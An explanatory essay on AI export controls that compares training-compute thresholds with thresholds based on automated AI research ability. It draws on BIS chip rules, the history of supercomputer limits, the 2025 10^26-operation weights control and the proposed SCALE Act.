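# Should export-control thresholds measure AI research ability instead of training compute?

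## What an export-control threshold does and what the two measures count

An export control requires government permission before listed goods, software or technology go abroad or to foreign persons. Most export controls cover dual-use items, such as machine tools, sensors and fast computer chips, which have commercial uses but can also serve a military or otherwise harmful purpose. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the dual-use system.

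An export control needs a threshold, the point at which an item matters enough to require a licence. For AI models, governments have mostly based this threshold on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Critics argue that training compute no longer tracks what models can do. Some of them would instead control a model once it can develop better AI with little or no human labour. The question is whether training compute, the ability to automate AI research, or some combination of the two should determine when a model requires a licence.

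### How a dual-use control works

BIS publishes a catalogue of controlled items, the Commerce Control List, in which each entry has a code. In 3A090, the entry for advanced AI chips, the 3 stands for electronics and the A for equipment and components; a D in place of the A would mean software, and an E would mean technology. Under the procedure in BIS's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart*, an exporter finds the entry that describes the item, which gives one or more reasons for control, such as national security. The exporter then looks up each reason on the Country Chart, a grid of countries against reasons. An X in the cell for the destination country means the shipment needs a licence unless a published exception applies.

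BIS gives a hypothetical example in which someone wants to send a $10,000 item to Chad, and the item falls under an entry with national-security and anti-terrorism controls. Chad has an X in the relevant national-security column and none in the anti-terrorism column. One X is enough to require a licence unless an exception applies. The exception for low-value shipments only goes up to $5,000 for this entry, so the exporter has one more exception to check before applying for a licence.

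A number often determines whether an item falls inside an entry. For AI chips, that number is "total processing performance", which BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives as twice the chip's peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second, times the bit length of the numbers. A score of 4,800 or more brings a chip under the strictest part of the entry. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) put Nvidia's A100 chip at 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. That figure already counts each multiply-and-add as two operations, so the A100's score is 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the threshold.

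A licence requirement means that exporters must apply for permission, and BIS decides separately how to review their applications. In January 2026, BIS (2026) moved chips such as Nvidia's H200 to case-by-case review for buyers in China and Macau, subject to certain conditions. The policy sets a ceiling of 21,000 on the same performance score and another ceiling on memory bandwidth.

Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026) explain in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* that a company, wherever it operates, needs a licence to receive advanced chips if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, Macau or another country in the same group as China. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent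 residency. This is called a deemed export, and it matters to AI companies because many of their researchers are foreign nationals. However, the University of Pittsburgh advises in *Export (EAR 734.2(B)(1) and ITAR 120.17)* that a foreign person in the United States does not need an export licence merely to operate a controlled machine.

BIS can also bypass the list by telling a single company, in what lawyers call an is-informed letter, that a specified transfer now needs a licence.

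### Four things a control can attach to

An AI export control can apply to chips, model weights, remote access to a model, or the end use of any of these. The choice of target limits which thresholds make sense.

An export-control entry for chips can only limit properties of the hardware, such as its speed, its memory and the rate at which data moves between processor and memory. It cannot set a threshold for research ability, because the same A100 can help to train a chatbot or run a weather forecast, and loading a better model onto it does not change its specifications. It cannot set a threshold for training compute either, because the total depends on how many chips the buyer runs and for how long.

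Model weights are the numbers learned in training, and they are enough to run a copy of the model. Sending a file of weights abroad is an export in the ordinary sense. Both measures can be applied to weights, because one can count the operations used in training and test the resulting model. The 2025 US control on weights trained with 10^26 or more operations remains in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, although BIS has said it will not enforce the control. The control classes weights as technology, so releasing them to a foreign employee can be a deemed export.

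Most people who use a strong model send text to a server and get text back, without ever holding the model's weights. The legal definition of an export covers shipping or transmitting an item, which fits copying a weights file much better than answering a question. A rule on access could still use either measure, because the model on the server has both a training-compute total and a set of abilities. Access may be nearly as useful as possession for AI research, because a customer who can put thousands of copies of a model to work on it has much of what the weights would provide, until the provider closes the account.

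End-use controls apply to transfers that no list entry covers. BIS warned in its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) that access to advanced chips for training AI models could help military intelligence and weapons programmes in China and other countries. The law firm A&O Shearman notes that a deal may need a licence on this ground even if nothing in it is on the Commerce Control List, provided the exporter knows or has reason to know of the use. The policy extends to chips for cloud companies that train models on behalf of Chinese customers, and Miller & Chevalier, another law firm, judged it potentially broader than the restrictions on model weights that BIS was then dropping.

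Research ability could affect chip controls only through a rule based on the buyer's intended use. Such a rule could require a licence for any chip that the seller knows, or has reason to know, the buyer intends to use to automate AI research. Sellers see orders and invoices but rarely see experiments, so much would depend on what "reason to know" means.

### Counting training compute

Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Hardware speed is measured in operations per second (FLOP/s), and the two are easy to confuse. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues) compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled. Heim and Koessler calculate that one A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP.

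Hardly anyone needs to meter the chips to get a usable figure. For a language model the standard estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute, N the number of parameters (the learned numbers that make up the weights) and D the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The 6 comes from the way training works. To process a token, the model multiplies incoming values by its parameters and adds up the results, at two operations per parameter, or 2N in all. The computer then goes backwards through the network to work out how each parameter should change to reduce the error. That pass costs about twice as much, 4N, because it needs one set of calculations for the parameters and another for the signals between layers. The sum is 6N per token and 6ND for the whole run. The estimate goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which leaves out the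 work of relating each token to earlier ones, a small share of the total unless the text is very long compared with the width of the model.

For example, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens.

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Meta reports the same figure, which is just under 40% of 10^26 and equals the output of roughly 200,000 A100s running at full speed for a week.

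A model's size alone does not determine its training compute. *UberWeb* (2026), which applies the estimate to a range of open models, puts an 8-billion-parameter Llama model at 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP and the equally large Qwen3-8B at 1.7 × 10^24. The Qwen figure is higher because its developers trained on 36 trillion tokens, compared with 15 trillion for Llama. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only part of the network, so N has to be the number of parameters active for that token. For a model with a trillion parameters, 50 billion of them active, trained on 10 trillion tokens, the correct estimate is 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Using the full parameter count would make the estimate 20 times too high.

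The formula describes pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of text. In 2024, Heim and Koessler wanted thresholds to count only that stage. They found that later fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total, and about 14% in the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. In an August 2026 report on automating AI research, IFP (the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank) calls reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers a key driver of recent progress, and adds that people outside the companies understand its effects poorly. In this kind of training, the model writes many attempts at each problem, and writing takes about 2N operations per token, so 6ND is a poor estimate of the compute used.

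The estimate also leaves out inference compute, the operations used to run the finished model. Llama 3.1 405B uses about 810 billion operations for each token it produces. A model can do better on a hard task by reasoning at length before answering, which uses more inference compute but doesn't change its training total.

### What automated AI research means

IFP divides the ability to do AI research into software engineering, which covers writing the code for experiments and training runs, and research taste, the judgement of which experiments are worth trying. It found clearer evidence of fast improvement in engineering than in taste. There are several stages between an assistant that completes lines of code and a system that builds its own successor, and a company can be at different stages in different parts of its work.

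| Degree | What the AI system does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Coding help | Writes and corrects code on request | Design experiments, check the code, run the project |
| Delegated tasks | Carries out a whole experiment to someone's specification | Decide what to try and judge the results |
| Choice of experiments | Proposes hypotheses, picks which to test, interprets the outcome | Set goals and budgets, review the work |
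| Full automation | Sets the direction and trains the next model | Little or nothing |

Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have estimated that full automation will arrive by 2028, according to IFP. A legal threshold would have to correspond to one row, and the boundaries between rows are imprecise.

Research acceleration, meaning how much faster AI progresses because AI helps with the research, is a separate quantity. A laboratory could automate nearly all of its research and still have to wait for chips or data. IFP accepts that full automation might only maintain the current rate of progress. So a rule triggered by the work a model can do and one triggered by the speed-up it causes could apply to the same model at different times.

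A state might care who obtains such a model because its value to the recipient could grow after the transfer. Anyone with the weights of a fully automated researcher and the chips to run them could put many copies to work on a stronger model. Few other controlled goods help their owner make a better version of the same good. IFP expects weights and research advances to become more valuable to intelligence services and rival companies as automation proceeds. It also worries that dangerous abilities, for instance in hacking or biology, could arrive faster than the defences against them, and that people would have less oversight of how new models are developed.

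How much an export control could achieve is open to dispute. IFP estimates that Chinese and open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) are about eight months behind the frontier, and concludes that restricting closed American models reduces risk only temporarily. On that estimate, a licence requirement would delay access to similar capabilities by months. Whether that delay is worth the lost sales and the slower spread of useful tools depends heavily on acceleration, because if the leader is pulling ahead quickly, an eight-month gap could mean a very large difference in ability.

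### Counting before training, testing afterwards

A developer chooses the number of parameters (N) and the amount of training data (D) before a training run begins, so the compute total can be closely estimated before the model exists. Outsiders can also check the total later, for example against the records of the company that supplied the computing power. Heim and Koessler count these as main advantages of a compute measure, as do Pistillo and colleagues, but neither group thinks compute is a good measure of danger. Heim and Koessler recommend using compute as a first filter and tests of ability to decide what precautions a model needs, because the tests track risk better but are much harder to carry out.

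Research ability cannot be calculated in advance in the same way. A developer can extrapolate from earlier models, but measuring it requires giving the model, or a partly trained version, research tasks with suitable tools and enough time. A low score may mean that the model is weak or that the testers did too little to bring out its best performance, which is known as weak elicitation. The result can also become outdated. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can be equivalent to as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute, so a model that falls below the threshold in March might cross it in June without further pre-training. A compute total stays fixed, but it becomes a less reliable guide to ability as better methods let developers reach the same ability with fewer operations.

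Timing matters less for export control than it would for a reporting law, whose purpose is early warning, because a company that plans to send finished weights abroad could test them first. Deemed exports are harder because foreign researchers on the team may have access to the weights from the first day of training. If the threshold measures research ability, the model could cross it in the middle of a run, and the company might not find out until the next test, when those researchers would already have access to weights that need a licence. A model also crosses a compute threshold partway through a run, but the company can work out the date beforehand and apply for licences in time.

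## Performance limits on supercomputers and AI chips

The United States published numerical limits on computer exports more than thirty years before it tried one on an AI model. Those limits are based on the speed of a machine or chip, not training compute. But a threshold for models could become outdated as these limits did, because the number stays fixed while the technology advances.

### From a list of machines to MTOPS

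Until the mid-1980s, nearly every computer sale to a communist country needed the Commerce Department's approval. Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart's *Building on the Basics* (1995), a Stanford study for the US government, describes how the personal computer made this unworkable. Factories around the world were making millions of small machines and selling them through many dealers, and in January 1985 Commerce stopped controlling the first generation of them. Supercomputers were easier to control because only a few companies, mostly American and Japanese, made them. From 1984 the US and Japanese governments coordinated exports of the ten or so fastest models by name.

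Manufacturers found that unpublished arrangement arbitrary, and in 1988 Congress made Commerce propose a public definition of a supercomputer. The first draft set the threshold at 160 million floating-point operations per second, the theoretical peak of the 1976 Cray-1. Two years later CoCom, the committee through which Western countries coordinated their export controls, adopted a broader measure in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). An MTOPS score combines how fast a computer's processors can carry out operations with the length of the numbers they work on. It depends only on the hardware, so an official could calculate it for a desktop as well as for a Cray.

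The United States and Japan set the limit at 195 MTOPS in 1991. An appendix to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), separate from the main panel's findings, already described fixed supercomputer thresholds as obsolete and suggested indexing them. By 1993 some engineering workstations exceeded the limit, and an employee of Silicon Graphics, which made them, challenged President Clinton about it when he visited. His administration wanted 2,000 MTOPS and, after talks with Japan, settled for 1,500 in early 1994. After more increases, the limit for countries such as China and Russia was 190,000 MTOPS by 2002, nearly a thousand times the 1991 figure.

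### The 1995 test

Goodman and colleagues wanted to replace this haggling with a calculation that others could repeat. In their test, a limit must be above the computing power that rivals can get despite export controls and below the power that the dangerous uses need.

The lower bound is the speed of the fastest machine that is already available in the countries of concern or that nobody can realistically keep from them. Machines are hard to control when they are small, sell in large numbers and pass through many hands. A licence requirement below this bound costs exporters money and denies those countries very little.

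The upper bound comes from the military uses. For each one, Goodman and colleagues asked the people who did the work how small a computer they could use and still get useful results. The answer often depends on how soon they need those results. If intelligence officers need to break an encryption key within 24 hours, a slower computer may be useless to them. The least demanding use above the lower bound sets the upper bound, because any higher limit would allow the export of the computers needed for it. This method also assumes that the rival can use the results, since a computer that can design an advanced fighter is of little benefit to a country that can't build one.

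In mid-1995 this gave a lower bound of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. One group of weapons research uses needed at least about 7,000, and a group of military operations, including defending ships against cruise missiles, needed at least about 10,000. So the limit could be set between roughly 5,000 and 7,000, and the 1,500 then in force was far too low. The changes to US policy that Clinton announced that October drew largely on *Building on the Basics*.

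But the gap between the bounds was shrinking. Goodman and colleagues expected the lower bound to reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997 and to pass 16,000 before the end of the decade. On that forecast, the research uses would be impossible to control within about two years and the military operations within five. The upper bound was falling because better algorithms let people do the same job on a smaller computer, and only new uses with heavier requirements could raise it.

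Once the two bounds cross, no limit is both high enough to enforce and low enough to cover the machines that matter. Measuring speed more exactly would not help. The government then has to drop the control, control something else, or accept that it is only making the rival's purchases slower and more expensive. Goodman and colleagues suspected that most national-security uses were already possible on uncontrollable machines, or would be by 2000, and they wanted the calculation redone at least every twelve months.

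The test can also be applied to AI models because it doesn't depend on MTOPS. The lower bound for a limit would be the best model a rival can already obtain, and the upper bound would be the weakest model that can do what the government fears. This applies whether the limit measures training compute or research ability.

### Clusters and the change of measure in 2006

An MTOPS limit works best when exporters have to ship a powerful computer as a single machine. During the 1990s, users learned to link ordinary workstations or PCs into a cluster and divide a large problem among them. The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* counts these clusters, as well as single machines, as high-performance computers. A buyer could assemble a cluster from parts that were each well under the limit, so no exporter had to ship the whole system.

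Goodman and colleagues had warned that the range of controllable machines could vanish if the industry turned to building blocks that anyone could buy and combine, and that a single score was a poor measure of networked systems. The connections between machines in a cluster were slow. This hurt simulations whose parts constantly exchange results, but it hardly mattered for work that splits into independent pieces, such as trying out encryption keys. Two systems with the same total MTOPS could therefore differ greatly in how useful they were to a weapons designer.

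In 2006 BIS replaced MTOPS with Adjusted Peak Performance:

APP = sum of (W × R) over all processors

Here R is a processor's peak rate of 64-bit floating-point operations, in trillions per second. The weight W is 0.9 for vector processors, the kind found in traditional supercomputers, and 0.3 for all others. The first limit was 0.75, which a machine made of non-vector processors reached at 0.75 / 0.3 = 2.5 trillion operations per second.

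The lower weight kept mass-market hardware out of the controls for longer, but buyers could still link several machines after delivery. The new measure also left out arithmetic on numbers shorter than 64 bits, which made sense for scientific computing in 2006. AI chips do most of their work on numbers of 16 bits or fewer, so BIS needed another measure to control them.

### How Nvidia designed chips to fit the limits

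In October 2022 BIS restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The restriction covered chips that had both a processing score of at least 4,800 and a rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. BIS included the second condition because a large training run spreads over thousands of chips that have to keep sharing their results, much like the simulations that ran badly on clusters.

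The controls covered only chips that met both conditions, so Nvidia could avoid them by getting below one of the two limits. It made the A800, an A100 with the data rate cut from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second, and the H800, an H100 with the rate cut from 900 to 400. Neither lost any speed in the arithmetic that AI training uses. The H800 could go to China without a licence even though its processing score was more than three times the limit.

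A year later BIS tightened the rules to stop sales of chips built to fall just below the limits, according to Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. It dropped the condition on data rate, so the processing score, renamed total processing performance, could trigger controls on its own. It also added performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. If the rules used only the total score, a large chip could be divided into four, each with a quarter of the score. All four might pass, and the buyer could package them together again. Performance density addresses this because each quarter has the same density as the original chip.

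The 2023 rule applies its strictest controls to any data-centre chip with a score of at least 4,800, or a score of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. A second tier starts at a score of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a score of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. The table applies both sets of limits to four Nvidia chips, using the company's published specifications.

| Chip | Processing score | Data rate to other chips (GB/s) | Density | China licence under 2022 limits | China licence under 2023 limits |
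|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | No | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | 19 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | No | No |

Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the 2023 rule. Its score is 32 points below the second tier, and its density is just below 3.2. Because the data rate no longer counted, Nvidia could give the chip the same 900 gigabytes per second as the H100, along with faster memory. Memory speed largely determines how quickly a chip can generate text from a finished model, so the H20 was good for inference, though poor for training.

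BIS had expected something like this. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023), sellers of some chips below the new density limit had to notify BIS before exporting them, and BIS could then restrict the sale. BIS stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 with an is-informed letter to Nvidia, then let them resume that summer. Covington's *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024) reports that a December 2024 rule had also created new controls on high-bandwidth memory.

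All of these Nvidia designs complied with the rules. Nvidia reduced whichever aspects of performance the regulation measured and kept as much of the rest as it could. An AI developer whose model is close to a threshold would probably do the same, whatever the threshold measures.

### What China may buy in late 2026

The limit of 4,800 is still in force, but it has mattered much less since January 2026, when BIS began reviewing license applications for the H200 and similar chips case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them. To qualify, a chip must have a processing score below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. Nvidia's H200 scores about 15,800. AMD's MI325X only just qualifies, with a score of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of about 6,000. Officials seem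 to have set these limits to include chips that were already on sale, unlike in 2022, when Nvidia designed chips to fit the limits.

The policy covers only exports from the United States. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) points out that the presumption of denial still applies to the same chip if it goes to China from a third country. Exporters must also send the chips through an independent American laboratory, and shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the maker ships to US customers. Importers pay a 25% tariff on chips brought in for this purpose, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026).

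*U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes records of licences that BIS approved for Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, which carry the note "Approved, not shipped". Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation to Chinese customers in the quarter to 25 October 2026. In November it said that it had stopped shipping them, without giving a reason. China was restricting imports to help its own chipmakers, and Financial Express reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland. The H200's performance has not changed since 2025, but the US government changed its policy on the chip, and China's policy then did more than the American limit to keep it out.

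The timing of updates has also depended on politics. BIS revised the chip controls every year from 2022, but ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* found no substantive update after December 2024. The next large revision took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it requires a licence for advanced chips bound for any data centre that provides Chinese companies with a combined processing score above 12,000,000, equal to about 760 H200s, and for most shipments to five more countries. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the government was split over whether to issue the rule.

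### A limit tied to China's own chips

The *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports Act* (2026), or SCALE Act, a bill in Congress, would remove much of this discretion. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on China, introduced it in April. AIP's *Semiconductor Controls Adjusted to Limit Exports (SCALE) Act of 2026* (2026) lists no cosponsors.

Under the bill, the Commerce Department and the Director of National Intelligence would assess China's AI hardware on published measures, including processing power, data rate between chips and memory bandwidth. Each year, Commerce would set a limit of no more than 110% of the performance of the best chip that China makes at scale, and refuse applications for any chip above it. "At scale" means serial production large enough to meet 25% of the yearly demand for AI hardware from China and the other countries the bill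 covers. Commerce could not lower the limit unless it told Congress of a specific threat. It would also deny by default any sale that raised the covered countries' total stock of AI hardware, including hardware they can access remotely, above 5% of the American stock.

For example, Huawei's Ascend 950PR scores about 8,000 at its announced speed of one quadrillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. If it were the reference chip, the limit would be 8,800, far below the H200's score. The older Ascend 910C reportedly scores about 12,800, which would raise the limit to about 14,100 and still exclude the H200.

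Whether either chip would qualify depends on how Commerce estimates demand. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* cites reports that Huawei is making 750,000 of its 950PR chips in 2026, which would pass the 25% test if total demand were three million such chips or fewer. The bill counts only chips made inside China, so it would leave out any that Huawei built from chips it allegedly obtained from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through front companies. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* puts the number of those TSMC chips at more than two million. The test also applies to each chip separately. American companies may apply to sell something slightly better than a Chinese chip that meets 25% of demand, but if two Chinese chips meet 20% each, neither qualifies and Commerce has to refuse every application.

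The production test does fix a weakness in the 1995 method. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) reports that in May 2025 BIS named three Huawei Ascend chips that it presumes meet the parameters of the controlled entry. If the best Chinese chip sets the lower bound, the limit of 4,800 is already too low. But a weapons laboratory in 1995 might have needed only one supercomputer, whereas an AI company needs tens of thousands of chips. The Foundation for American Innovation puts Huawei's output of the 950PR at less than 1% of the production of American-designed chips, after adjusting for quality. A rival that can make a good chip may still be very short of them, and a limit can have some effect until the shortage ends.

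The bill's limit rises with Chinese production whether or not the next chip up would make a dangerous use possible, so it leaves out the other half of the test. This makes the limit easier to administer, because officials can look up a chip's speed instead of having to agree on which uses are dangerous and how much computing they need. It also suits AI chips, since no single chip determines whether a given model can be trained.

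Congress could tie a limit on models to the best Chinese model in the same way. For a limit based on training compute, officials would have to estimate how much compute the Chinese developer had used. If the limit were based on research ability, they would have to test the model itself, which they could not do if the developer kept its strongest model for internal use.

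## The 2025 US control on model weights trained with 10^26 operations

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) first put a numerical limit on AI models in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, extended the chip controls to every country and added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List, which covers the weights of any unpublished model trained with 10^26 or more operations. Some reporting laws use the same figure. Companies had until 15 May to comply, but days before the deadline the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, so in practice no company has had to apply for a licence under 4E091. The officials who drafted the entry still had to answer questions that any limit on models raises, such as what to count and how to treat models that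 anyone can download.

### What counted towards the total

The entry counts the operations used in pre-training and all later training, including fine-tuning, but not those used to collect and curate the data. In its technical notes, BIS works through an example of a single-layer network and arrives at the standard 6ND formula. The notes cover "all steps" of training, which probably include the attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning, although the notes don't mention them.

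A developer could still have kept the count low by training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a method called distillation. BIS therefore required that if more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer add the operations spent generating that data to the count. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add that model's training compute.

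Suppose a company trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations, mostly on unpublished text from another model. That other model took 8 × 10^25 operations to train and a further 10^24 to write the text. If its weights are unpublished, the new model's official total is

5 × 10^25 + 8 × 10^25 + 0.1 × 10^25 = 1.31 × 10^26

and the new model needs a licence. If the weights of the model that wrote the text are public, the total is only 5.1 × 10^25, about half the limit.

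Counting this way makes the total a better guide to ability, because a distilled model gains some of the stronger model's skills. But it also makes the total harder to check. A cloud company's records show how many chips a customer used and for how long, but not where the training data came from. A developer that distilled a competitor's closed model would also have to add a training total that the competitor may not have disclosed.

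### Published models and a limit that was meant to rise

US export rules generally don't restrict published information, and BIS followed that practice by exempting published model weights. It also defended the exemption on its merits. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it judged the best open-weight models weaker than the best closed ones. Open weights also let small companies build products such as translation tools, and let independent researchers study the risks. BIS concluded that these benefits outweighed the dangers "for now".

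Under the exemption, a company that needed a licence to send its weights to one customer in India could have avoided the requirement by posting them online, where anyone, including the Chinese military, could download them. BIS seems to have relied on companies to keep the strongest models closed out of commercial self-interest.

Companies often take a published model and train it further in private. The entry exempted the resulting weights unless the extra training exceeded 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of a second figure, whichever was higher. (BIS's introduction to the rule gives the first number as 2 × 10^25 instead.) For example, if a company added 2 × 10^25 operations to an open model trained with 9 × 10^25, the total would pass 10^26 but the weights would stay exempt. If it added 3 × 10^25, the weights would need a licence.

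The second figure let BIS raise the limit as open models improved. Officials would use "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks" to find the most capable published model, then estimate how many operations it would take to train an equally capable one with the most efficient published methods. Closed models trained with fewer operations than that would be exempt. BIS reasoned that nobody would steal a closed model if a better one was free. Exporters could classify their own models using BIS guidance or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy, or ask BIS to decide.

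Even this compute limit depended on tests of ability, and the method of converting ability back into operations has a flaw. Suppose the best open model has abilities that would take 3 × 10^26 operations to reproduce. Every closed model trained with fewer operations than that becomes exempt, as the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) intended. But if the open model's developers had published a way to reach the same abilities with 5 × 10^24 operations, the estimate would fall far below 10^26 and the limit would stay where it was. A closed model trained less efficiently, with 2 × 10^26 operations, would still need a licence even if the open model was better. In its introduction to the rule, BIS described the exemption as covering closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model", which is a comparison of abilities. The entry achieves that only if open developers need about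 as much compute as closed ones to reach the same abilities.

BIS added that the estimate "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements". This gives exporters some certainty, because a limit that had already risen would not fall again, but it does not raise the limit.

### Which transfers needed a licence

4E091 applied to every destination, with an exception for companies based in the United States or 18 other places, including Britain, Japan, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan. The exception depended mainly on where the recipient, or its ultimate parent company, had its headquarters.

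| Recipient's headquarters | Destination of the weights | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| US or one of the 18 | Anywhere except Macau and China's country group | Exempt if the storage site meets security conditions |
| US or one of the 18 | Macau or China's country group | Licence needed |
| Anywhere else | Any country | Licence needed, and BIS presumes refusal |

AGORA, a database of AI laws, includes the security conditions in its plain-text copy of the rule, *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*. Companies had to store the weights on dedicated devices in windowless server rooms and limit how fast data could leave through any connection to the model. By default, BIS would refuse other recipients, because a thief can copy weights with ordinary computers, and after a single leak the weights would be hard to contain.

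The rule also allowed most deemed exports by exempting permanent regular employees of companies based in the United States or the 18 other places, so an American laboratory could let its Chinese or Indian staff work with the weights. A limit based on research ability could include the same exemption, so that a company would not be in breach because of its foreign staff's access if a model crossed the limit during training.

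Customers abroad could still use the models over the internet. BIS imposed no new restrictions on apps or programming interfaces, and said that restricting weights while allowing access would preserve most of the benefits. In 2026 the Commerce Department did order restrictions on access to two Anthropic models, but that order did not rely on a compute limit.

### Models trained abroad and in rented data centres

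BIS used a foreign direct product rule to stop developers from avoiding 4E091 by training models in another country. Such rules extend US export law to certain things made abroad with American technology. BIS treated the data centre as a factory and its advanced chips as major components of that factory. If those chips were subject to US export controls, so were any weights above the limit that were trained there.

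A Brazilian company that trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations on Nvidia chips in São Paulo would therefore need permission from BIS to send the weights to a customer in India, and BIS would refuse by default. The company would still need permission if it later fine-tuned the model on chips outside US control. The rule would not apply if the company did all the training on such chips, but BIS thought this unlikely because it had found that many foreign developers working at this scale used chips made with US technology.

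A foreign developer can also rent chips in the United States, train a model on them and export the weights. BIS's guidance to exporters lists red flags, or signs that a deal may break the rules, and the Diffusion Rule added red flag 28 for cloud providers. It applied when a provider helped to train a 4E091 model for a company based outside the United States and the 18 other places, even if the company used an American subsidiary. The provider was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights. If the customer did, the provider had to apply for a licence or tell the customer to get one. A provider that ignored the red flag risked aiding and abetting a violation.

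A compute limit suits this part of the rule well, because the provider can estimate the number of operations from its own records, at least if the customer does all its training in one place. Under a limit based on research ability, the provider would have to test the customer's model.

### Why BIS chose 10^26

BIS called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for a model's performance. It cited research showing that performance depends on the number of parameters, the amount of data and the compute, and it noted that developers set a compute budget before they begin. But it claimed a consensus on this relationship only for models with "a fixed model architecture". It also accepted that better measures might appear and promised to consider them.

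BIS gave two reasons for setting the threshold at 10^26 operations, and they roughly match the lower and upper bounds that Goodman and colleagues had proposed for supercomputers in 1995. The reason matching the lower bound was that models trained with fewer operations were already stored around the world and available from foreign sources, so controlling them would achieve nothing. The reason matching the upper bound was that experts across the government agreed that the next generation of models, at 10^26, would "significantly reduce the barriers" to activities that threaten national security.

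The upper bound is much weaker than the lower one. BIS listed dangers including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and mass surveillance, but not automated AI research. It published no tests linking any of the listed dangers to 10^26 operations. The number was a forecast about models that mostly did not exist yet.

Christopher Kanan, an AI researcher at the University of Rochester, objected in a comment to BIS that the rule assumed larger training runs would automatically lead to something dangerous. He also posted the comment on Hacker News as chriskanan (2025). In another post, *Comment by chriskanan*, he calculated that more than 70,000 H100 chips would need a month to perform 10^26 operations, which implies that the chips run at a little over half their peak speed. He argued that the rule ignored better algorithms, and that the threshold meant even less now that developers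 were getting better answers by using more compute when the model runs.

BIS partly addressed dangerousness by using compute as a proxy for performance and leaving the judgement about danger to its experts. It dealt poorly with improvements in algorithms. The entry allowed the limit to rise to release models that had become ordinary, but had no way to lower it to cover a more capable model trained with less compute. If better methods let a developer match a 10^26 model with 5 × 10^25 operations, the developer could export the new model's weights anywhere that BIS's other controls allowed. BIS promised only to consider other measures, and it set no date or procedure for doing so.

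The entry leaves out inference compute. The rule's chip controls would have limited how much inference compute some recipients had, but BIS set those limits based on training.

### Objections to the country tiers and chip quotas

Much of the rule dealt with chips and did not use the 10^26 threshold. It divided the world into three tiers. Companies in the 18 favoured places could buy chips with few restrictions, while China and the others in its tier stayed under the existing strict controls. Every other country got a quota for 2025 to 2027, set at a total processing score of 790 million, or about 50,000 H100s. Companies there could get more chips by meeting security conditions, and small orders were exempt.

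The quotas were separate from the compute limit and served a different purpose. Based on Kanan's estimate, a developer given a country's whole quota of chips could reach 10^26 operations in about six weeks. The government could have replaced the quotas with something simpler, or dropped 4E091, without changing the other rule.

Critics often objected to the rule as a whole. Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025) reports that Nvidia, which sells the chips, opposed it as soon as BIS announced it. The Cato Institute published a comment arguing that American developers need their models to spread around the world to collect usage data. This objection applies to restricting models by any measure, and it is weaker against 4E091 than against a ban on access, since foreigners could still use the models online.

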